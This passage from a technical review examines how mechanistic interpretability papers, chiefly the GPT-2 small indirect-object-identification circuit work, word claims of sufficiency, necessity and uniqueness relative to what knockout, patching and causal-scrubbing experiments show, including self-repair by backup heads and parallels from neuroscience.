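Wang and colleagues call their work an "attempt" at reverse-engineering. Without that qualifier, "reverse-engineering" would be the strongest word on the list. They also say in their discussion that they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the effect of the MLP layers. A summary that shortens the phrase to "researchers reverse-engineered the behaviour" turns a statement about what they tried to do into a claim about completeness and roles.

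The phrase "the circuit" can imply that no other circuit would do, but Joshi and colleagues caution that it may only be a name for the circuit the researchers found. In the IOI paper, for example, Wang and colleagues first write that they discovered "a circuit of 26 attention heads", and begin the next sentence with "The circuit". English requires the definite article there, whether or not the circuit is unique. The phrase is more suspect when nothing earlier in the text explains the definite article, as in a title or a press summary.

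### Claims about what a component does

The four claims are about which components belong in the subgraph. "Name mover heads copy names" is a claim about what particular components do. A circuit could pass all four tests even if the researchers who found it had misidentified the job of every component in it. Knocking out a component removes everything it contributes, so the damage shows how much the contribution mattered but not what it was.

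Wang and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments to test the heads' roles. To test the name movers, they took the model's internal vector for a name after the first MLP layer and calculated what a head would write if it attended perfectly to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is direct evidence of copying that doesn't depend on a knockout.

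Wang and colleagues also tested whether the induction and duplicate-token heads pass the repeated name itself ("John") or its position in the sentence to the S-inhibition heads. They replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the replacement signalled a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement came from a sentence with a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% of that amount. So the induction and duplicate-token heads mainly pass on a position. Mean ablation would have removed the name and the position together, so it could not have shown which one these heads pass on.

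Causal scrubbing extends this kind of test to a whole explanation. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, presents it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. Such a hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable, as Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains. The experimenter swaps them for activations from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour persists.

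Suppose the duplicate-token heads pass on only the position of the first "John". Replacing their output on the Mary-and-John sentence with their output on a sentence about Alice and Tom that has its names in the same places should then not damage performance. If the swap damages performance, the heads were passing on something else that mattered. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model's induction behaviour and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

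Passing the test is more informative when the hypothesis allows more swaps. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows none, so it passes automatically without explaining anything.

A related theory, causal abstraction, compares the model with an algorithm that a person can follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Changing a step of the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the matching part of the model. In the IOI algorithm, changing the repeated name from John to Mary changes the answer from Mary to John. If the S-inhibition heads carry out that step, the corresponding change to their output should make GPT-2 small answer "John" too.

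New prompts can also test an algorithm. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The result fits the proposed algorithm, but it also fits a circuit that picks the least frequent name, since both names now occur twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

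The paper also lists tests of the heads' roles that were not run for lack of time. One would have examined the weights of the duplicate-token heads to check whether they detect matching tokens. The evidence for a role can therefore vary between classes of heads in the same circuit, so it is worth checking each class separately.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, dated 2021 to 2026, and rated both the method and the wording on a three-level scale devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

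| Level | Question | Methods placed here | Wording placed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B go together? | Training a classifier to read information from activations | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Knockouts, activation patching | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would B have been different if A had been? | Causal scrubbing, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "is responsible for", "the circuit" |

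A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval 44 to 63%) had a gap. Most were one level too high, and 23 were two levels too high. The 16 papers on circuit discovery had the highest mean rate of any group, 0.64, and applied papers had the lowest, 0.35. The rate was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

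In 12 of the 99 cases, the gap depended entirely on a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting those as acceptable lowers the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues therefore give the robust result as 47 to 54%, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

The scale puts the usual methods of circuit papers, knockouts and patching, on its middle level, but puts "the circuit", "performs", "is responsible for" and "uses X to do Y" on its top level. Almost any circuit paper written in the field's normal vocabulary will therefore have gaps between its wording and its methods. The audit is good evidence that this vocabulary can mislead an outsider, but much weaker evidence that researchers believe more than they have shown.

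Hedges add to this problem because they did not affect the level a claim received. A claim that a layer "may encode" something received the same level as a claim that it "encodes" it. If a paper's abstract referred to "the circuit" and its discussion said that others might exist, that qualification did not change the level either. The annotation notes mention an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims, but they did not track qualifications made elsewhere in a paper.

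The scale is also applied inconsistently. The instructions for annotators put "encodes" at the top level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for writers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. If a researcher trained a classifier on activations and reported that the model "encodes" a property, there would be no gap by the checklist's standard but a gap of two levels by the annotators'.

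Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 that they had set in advance as substantial. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of the claims. The share of claims that a model rated as too strong ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 rated 42% as too strong when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the main ratings.

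The choice of annotator therefore changes the result by more than the 95% interval suggests, because the interval covers only the variation between papers. Agreement between the models would not have proved the ratings right, because they all learned from much of the same research literature.

Given these figures, if a single language model converted a paper's prose into tests, the choice of model would often determine which claim gets tested. Agreement could be even lower when sorting sentences into the four claims and claims about roles, because that requires finer distinctions than placing them on three levels. The models in the audit date from 2025, and newer ones may classify sentences more consistently. But some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous sentences, and a better model cannot remove that ambiguity.

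It would be more reliable to have several models list the possible readings of each sentence and the test for each reading. Where the models disagree, a person should check the paper or ask its authors, or else run every test. The models agreed more about methods, so it is safer to have them identify which experiments a paper reports.

### Necessity on one prompt and on average

One of the case studies that Joshi and colleagues present is titled "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". Researchers patch a set of components S, find that the behaviour changes, and write that S is the mechanism for the behaviour. According to Joshi and colleagues, the experiment shows only that

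average of p(y | do(h_S = h′), x) ≠ average of p(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y the model's output and h_S the activations of S. The "do" means that the experimenter sets those activations to h′, and both averages are over prompts. In words, intervening on S is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might shift it just as well, so S need not be the only mechanism. Nor, they argue, does the result show that S is necessary, because necessity is a counterfactual claim about a specific prompt x₀:

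y(x₀, with h_S set to 0) ≠ y(x₀)

In this argument, "sufficient" describes an intervention that is enough to change the output, whereas it usually describes a circuit that can produce the behaviour by itself. A knockout that ruins the model's performance is sufficient in the first sense, although most researchers would report it as evidence of necessity. So the case study is right that patching S does not make S the mechanism, but it does not show that knockouts are irrelevant to necessity.

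Joshi and colleagues say that the counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed. In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". Patching replaces the activations, but they say a counterfactual also requires inferring whatever unrecorded factors shaped the original run and holding them constant.

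This requirement is relatively easy to meet for a transformer. The weights and the prompt determine every activation and logit, so there are no unrecorded factors to infer, and patching the model on that one prompt shows what it would have done. Randomness enters only afterwards, when a program samples a token from the probabilities. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as open.

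The experimenter still has to choose which parts of the model may respond to the change. For example, holding the backup heads at their normal outputs would have stopped them from compensating for the name movers. Whether the name movers count as necessary depends on whether the writer means an experiment that lets the backups respond or one that holds them fixed. This is true for a single prompt as well as for an average over prompts.

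Other papers accept necessity claims that hold on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says "Ablation suggests necessity on a distribution". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures necessity with zero ablation, then repeats the main experiments with mean ablation to see whether the results hold. On this view, a necessity claim describes a population of prompts.

Averages support such claims, but they can hide differences between prompts. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt. Knocking out one head lowers it to 1 on all of them. Knocking out another leaves it at 4 on half the prompts and lowers it to −2 on the rest. Both knockouts lower the average to 1, but only the second head is necessary for the right answer, and only on half the prompts. An average can also stay the same while every output changes, if increases on some prompts cancel decreases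 on others.

The population-level claim is legitimate as long as the writer makes clear that it is one. F is an average, so every necessity claim defined in terms of F is a population-level claim, and "individual" in "individual necessity" refers to a single component, not a single prompt. A careful writer would report that knocking out a head lowers the average score on a stated set of prompts, and would add the share of prompts on which the answer changes. The dispute also affects the audit, because "necessary" is one level too strong for an ablation under the audit's instructions, but anyone who accepts population-level necessity would not count that as a gap.

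### "Necessary and sufficient" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about these words for nearly fifty years. In 1978, Kupfermann and Weiss objected in *The command neuron concept* that colleagues were calling a cell a "command neuron" merely because stimulating it evoked some response. They proposed reserving the term for a neuron that is necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. Removing the neuron should stop a stimulus from eliciting the behaviour, and firing it in its normal pattern should produce the complete behaviour.

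Kupfermann and Weiss also recognised that a group of neurons might meet both criteria, necessity and sufficiency, even if no single member did. They called such a group a command system. This is the same as the distinction between joint and individual necessity. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), they recalled that the debate had largely been about whether such a narrow definition of a command neuron was useful.

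Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, separates what neuroscientists do, what they say and what they mean. For example, when they silence a circuit and a behaviour stops, they say that the circuit is necessary and mean that the animal cannot produce the behaviour without it. In his view, the experiment shows only that silencing the circuit is a way to block the behaviour under those conditions. He suggests calling such results "relative-contingent" necessity and sufficiency, and points out that most of them hold only for averages over trials and animals.

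Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) wanted biologists to stop using the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, a necessary and sufficient condition defines a class. For example, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because all squares and no other polygons have them. A gene or neuron with a redundant partner does not define a class in this way, because it can be sufficient without being necessary. Yoshihara and Yoshihara proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead, according to EASE's *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (2018), a notice for science editors.

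Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds or increases it, and not as a definition. They accept one of the Yoshiharas' points, that when an experimenter activates and then silences a whole population of neurons, different neurons may be responsible for the two results. They suggest writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population" in such cases. The same qualification suits a circuit of 26 heads, since a result for the whole set may not hold for each head.

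The two sides also disagreed about how much a necessity result is worth. The Yoshiharas imagined an animal that stops fighting because it has lost the neurons that move its legs. Anderson and Sternberg answer by distinguishing permissive causes from instructive ones. A car needs petrol to run, but a full tank does not make it go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator does. Removing a component cannot distinguish the two kinds of cause, so a further experiment has to increase the component's activity. Knockouts in language models have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small fails at indirect object identification (IOI) without its first MLP layer, but this does not show that the layer does anything specific to names.

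Anderson and Sternberg have the better argument about the wording, provided that readers know which two experiments the shorthand refers to. Interpretability researchers cannot assume this, because "sufficient" has a different meaning in their field. A biologist who activates a neuron leaves the rest of the animal in place. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, Grace Lindsay writes that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim" and observes that a brain structure said to be sufficient for a mouse's cries still needs working lungs and vocal cords.

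The closest equivalent for a language model is denoising, which leaves the rest of the model running too. Researchers can also knock out everything else and run the circuit alone, which biologists can't do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but its test is to patch the component into a corrupted run, where all the others are also active. To interpret "sufficient" in a circuit paper, a reader therefore needs to know whether the rest of the model was running or knocked out during the test.

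## Testing whether the circuit is sufficient

To test sufficiency, researchers keep the circuit, knock out everything else and compare the result with the full model's.

### The procedure and the IOI result

1. Choose the prompts, the score and the kind of knockout before looking at any results. If possible, use prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, since a search can pick up quirks of its own prompts.
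2. Run the full model on every prompt and average the scores. This gives F(M).
3. Knock out every component outside the circuit, run the same prompts and average again. This gives F(C).
4. Knock out the circuit as well. This gives F(∅).
5. Compare F(C) with F(M), both on average and prompt by prompt.

Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46 for the IOI circuit, so the circuit scores about 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. The circuit's score corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of the right name, compared with 35 to 1 for the model.

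The 87% figure was calculated without step 4, so it counts a score of 0 as total failure. That is reasonable for a logit difference, because a model with no preference between the two names scores 0. It would be misleading for accuracy, because guessing between two names is right half the time. If the model were right on every prompt and the circuit on 90% of them, the circuit would achieve only 80% of the model's improvement over guessing.

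### Performing the task or reproducing the model

Wang and colleagues describe a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task as well as the whole model, but the gap they report measures how far the circuit's score is from the model's in either direction. A circuit that scored 4.02 would do the task better than GPT-2 small, yet its gap would also be 0.46.

A higher score than the full model's supports the claim that the circuit can do the task, but it counts against the claim that the circuit reproduces the model, because the model must contain something that lowers the score and is missing from the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers have this effect.

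Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found some circuits that score higher than the full model and others that score lower. They studied sentences that are ambiguous partway through. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, since either a full stop or "was" could follow.

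Their circuits consist of features, not attention heads. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to split a model's activations into parts that are easier to interpret, supplies the features. Hanna and Mueller kept the features with the largest estimated effects on the choice between the two continuations, and used a version of the rescaled faithfulness score:

faithfulness = average over x of [m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / [m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

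Here x is a prompt, m is the difference between the logits of the two continuations, and ∅ means that every feature is set to zero. As before, a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model.

| Model | Ambiguous sentence | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | The guitarist knew the song | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | After the politician signed the bill | 65 | 3.48 |
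| Gemma-2-2b | The guitarist knew the song | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | After the politician signed the bill | 182 | 0.23 |

The circuit that scores 0.07 recovers 7% of the model's shift away from the empty-circuit value. The circuit that scores 3.48 shifts the logit difference about three and a half times as far as the model does. Hanna and Mueller think this second circuit lacks many of the features that favour the comma, so the opposing features are not offset enough. It matches the model less closely than the circuit that scores 0.07, even though it has the highest score of the four.

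The researchers also helped all four circuits by leaving the features of the earliest layers running, whether or not the search had selected them. When they included more features, faithfulness moved towards 1, though not steadily. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The researchers therefore claim to have described only the most influential features, not the whole mechanism.

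### What an average can hide

Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and a circuit's is 7 on the first and −1 on the second. Both average 3, so the gap between the averages is zero, even though the circuit is far more confident than the model on the first prompt and gives the wrong name on the second.

Miller and colleagues found a milder version of this in the IOI circuit. The share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers varies greatly across prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

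The percentage also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues average the scores and then divide, whereas Hanna and Mueller divide on each prompt and then average. If the model scores 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, the circuit scores 3 and 1, and an empty circuit scores 0 on both, averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 540%. The second prompt dominates that average because the model has almost no preference there. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher percentages, so the 87% is not directly comparable with Hanna and Mueller's figures.

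Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt is safer, because overshoots then can't cancel shortfalls. In the example with scores of 7 and −1, this measure gives 4 instead of 0.

### Comparison with the model and with random circuits

Even a careful measure of the gap doesn't tell a reader how small a gap should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supply two reference points, the model itself and a set of random circuits. (They also test necessity and minimality.)

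They examined six circuits from earlier work. Two are hard-coded in compiled transformers. One of these, which Miller and colleagues also used, computes the proportion of x's, and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

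The equivalence test starts from the idea that if a circuit is as good as its model, each should outscore the other about equally often. For each prompt x, Shi and colleagues calculate

Δ(x) = s(C(x)) − s(M(x))

where s is the task score. A circuit passes if the share of prompts with a positive Δ is statistically compatible with a true rate between 40% and 60%. The hard-coded circuits pass by construction, because their outputs are identical to their models'. None of the other four passes. (The caption to the summary table gives its ticks and crosses the opposite meaning, but the text is clear about which circuits pass.)

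| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence test | Size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 24% | Fails | 90% |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fails | 90% |
| Docstring | 10% | Fails | 30% |
| Induction | 3% | Fails | 30% |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below on the rest would pass. Failing is therefore good evidence of a consistent difference, but not of a large one. Passing is weaker evidence of equivalence, because equivalence is the null hypothesis and a small sample may not be enough to reject it even if it is false. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

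The last column comes from their sufficiency test, which compares the circuit with random ones. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it reaches a chosen size. They draw 100 of these and measure how closely each matches the model, using the squared gap on each prompt. The candidate circuit passes if its chance of beating a random circuit is significantly above 90%, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100.

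Shi and colleagues then make the test harder by using larger random circuits. If the candidate contains everything that matters, a random circuit should match it only by containing it, which is more likely when the random circuit is larger. The IOI and greater-than circuits still outperformed random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits outperformed those with 30%.

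These percentages do not rank the four circuits by quality, because how soon a random circuit contains a given circuit depends on that circuit's size and model. The docstring and induction circuits, for example, are small and come from toy models. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each circuit's results with the probability that a random circuit contains it. By this measure, the induction circuit is closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although their results against random circuits look similar.

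The IOI circuit fails the first test but passes the second because the second uses a weaker meaning of "sufficient". A circuit that kept only 40% of the model's score could pass the second test if the random circuits kept less. Passing it justifies calling a circuit "more faithful than nearly all random circuits of its size", but not "as good as the model".

### Other circuits may do as well

A network can contain more than one sufficient circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each of these circuits could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways.

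They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where 3,209 were valid. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

These counts include every circuit that works, and many may differ by only one or two parts. The networks are also far simpler than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in language models, but argue that anyone who believes it doesn't must show why.

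In GPT-2 small, quite different circuits can each be sufficient for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalises a new circuit for reusing the edges of an earlier one. The search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both rank the correct name above the other one on every prompt under zero ablation. They share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected for two random sets of the same sizes. Even without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points gave circuits with an average of 987 edges and an average accuracy of 99.95%, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

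These circuits had to perform the task but not reproduce the model. The same paper repeats the search with EdgePruning under two objectives. The two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges when they only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Requiring a closer match to the model therefore rules out many alternatives, but more than one circuit still qualifies.

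Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In every model above the smallest, a core shared by most of the word groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Finding a second sufficient circuit therefore shows that the first is not unique, but does not prove that the model has two mechanisms.

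The number of alternative circuits may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

### The result may depend on the knockout

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit while varying the details of the knockout, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%. The score rose substantially when they knocked out individual edges instead of whole heads, and it also rose when they used more reference prompts to calculate the means for mean ablation. It fell when they replaced mean ablation with swapped inputs, or when they knocked out heads at every token position instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies. The circuit is defined by edges at particular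 positions, so the version of the test that keeps exactly those edges represents the hypothesis best, but its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that a different choice of test might have led the original researchers to a different circuit. The problem also affects newer work on neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zero ablation and swapped inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

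### The circuit may fail on other prompts

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on prompts that repeat both names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the 26-head circuit on similar prompts with one or two extra mentions of Mary, using 200 prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
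|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of Mary make the task much harder for the model but hardly affect the circuit. The circuit therefore succeeds if the test is only whether it performs the task, but it becomes a worse copy of the model with each extra mention.

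Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's better performance to the knockout, which removes information that misleads the full model. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", so the knockout removes the paths from all the other words, including the second "Mary". These heads can then signal only that John's name is repeated, and the later heads steer the answer away from John. In the full model, information about the second "Mary" also gets through, and some of the heads divide their attention between the two names.

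Ordinary prompts repeat only one name, so the missing paths have little effect on them and the original test could not reveal the gap. Adding 10 edges from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's score to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. For the prompts with three mentions, adding 20 edges lowered it to 0.974, or 79% of the model's. Neither change added a head, so the original heads can come fairly close to the model on the new prompts, but only with connections that the original circuit lacks.

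A broader test suggests that such failures are common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports extracting a separate circuit for each of several variants of a task and testing each circuit on the other variants. Both circuits were faithful on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. A circuit's sufficiency on one prompt format is therefore weak evidence that it will be sufficient on another, even when a person would call both the same task.

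## Testing whether the components are necessary

To test necessity, researchers knock out either a single component or the whole circuit and leave the rest of the model running.

### Two procedures

To test a single component v:

1. Choose the prompts, the score and the kind of knockout, then run the intact model to get F(M).
2. Knock out v alone, let every later component respond to the change, and average the scores. This gives F(M \ {v}).
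3. Do the same with other components of the same type, to see how much damage an arbitrary knockout does.
4. Knock out v again while holding the later components at their normal outputs. If the damage is greater this time, other components were compensating in step 2.

If the score clearly drops in step 2, the researcher can write "knocking out this head lowers the average score on these prompts". If the score does not drop, the researcher can write "the model can do without this head on these prompts", but not "the model does not use this head".

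To test a whole circuit C:

1. Knock out all of C at once and average the scores. This gives F(M \ C).
2. Knock out every candidate component to get F(∅), and compare the two.
3. Knock out random sets of the same size as C.
4. Repeat the knockout of C on unrelated tasks, to see whether the damage is particular to this one.

If F(M \ C) is close to F(∅), this supports the claim that the model does no better without the circuit than with everything knocked out. This claim is about the circuit as a whole and does not imply that any single component in it is necessary.

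### The name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues' best-known knockout falls between the two procedures because it removed one class of three heads, the name movers of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. They had found these heads by path patching, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, in this case the logits. All other attention heads keep their normal outputs. Three heads sharply lowered the logit difference when patched this way, and two others, the negative name movers, raised it. On average, 59% of the three name movers' attention went to the right name.

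When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once and let the other heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%. To find out why, they repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out, and found that other heads were compensating. Heads that had previously increased the logit difference slightly now increased it the most. The negative name movers also reduced it less than before, and one of them now increased it.

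Some of the heads that now supported the right name were S-inhibition heads, which already had a class of their own. The eight backup name movers are the unclassified heads that passed the 2% threshold. The researchers also looked at what these eight do when nothing has been knocked out:

- Four behave much like name movers.
- Two attend equally to both names and copy both.
- One attends more to the first "John" and copies that.
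- One attends to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying the name, while the appendix describes it as writing negatively.

The eight backups therefore share a response to one knockout, not a single function in the intact model. Wang and colleagues report that changing which backups are chosen makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

They guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn to cope with missing parts.

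### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is knocked out and later layers are allowed to change. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since a knockout can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.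 In one example, knocking out attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more.

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from attention layers that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer and now lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a knockout cannot distinguish these two cases. The model's output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x is a component that normally equals u.

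- Erasure: f = −x. The output is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is always u.

Setting x to 0 does not change the output under either self-repair or erasure. But under self-repair x supplied the whole output before the knockout, while under erasure its contribution never reached the output.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If knocking out a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

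Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and will still stand out after partial repair. Heads near the threshold are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

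They also found that a model can repair itself without any component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size, an operation called LayerNorm. Removing a head's output often makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. If S and S′ are the vector's size before and after the knockout, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

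change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The rescaling also depends on the kind of knockout. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most with swapped inputs, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

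Erasure also occurs in single neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects and the logit falls by 0.3. This is the head's net contribution, so the knockout gives the right answer if the question is what the head contributed overall.

Newer models may contain a lot of this opposition. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers routinely cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled the previous layer's output from zero to twice its normal size before it reached the next layer. The next layer opposed larger outputs more strongly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in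 the model. They caution that removing the output puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

A small drop after a knockout can therefore mean that a backup component took over, but it can also happen without a backup, if an opposing effect disappeared or rescaling amplified the remaining signal.

"Backup" may be a misleading name for the eight heads in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also move names on more general text with nothing knocked out. The heads also began to move names when given the vector that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a signal that a name needs copying, and that the name movers, which are mostly in earlier layers, remove the signal after responding to it. In that case, the backups are ordinary name movers that normally do little on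 IOI prompts.

This fits a broader hypothesis that each layer refines the current prediction, so later layers make up for whatever earlier layers fail to do. Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against it. In their experience, later components do not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads, perhaps because few other heads can perform the same functions. A single knockout should be more informative for heads like these.

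### Whether a component with a backup is a cause

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like this. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies one of their standard examples to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw.

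Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Overdetermination would occur if, for example, two neurons fed a third and either was enough to bring it close to its maximum. Testing the two neurons one at a time would miss both, as with an OR gate. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, because components' contributions usually add up, so removing any one has some effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small in 2025 are possible cases, but noising and denoising would give the same results whether both inputs were active or one was on standby.

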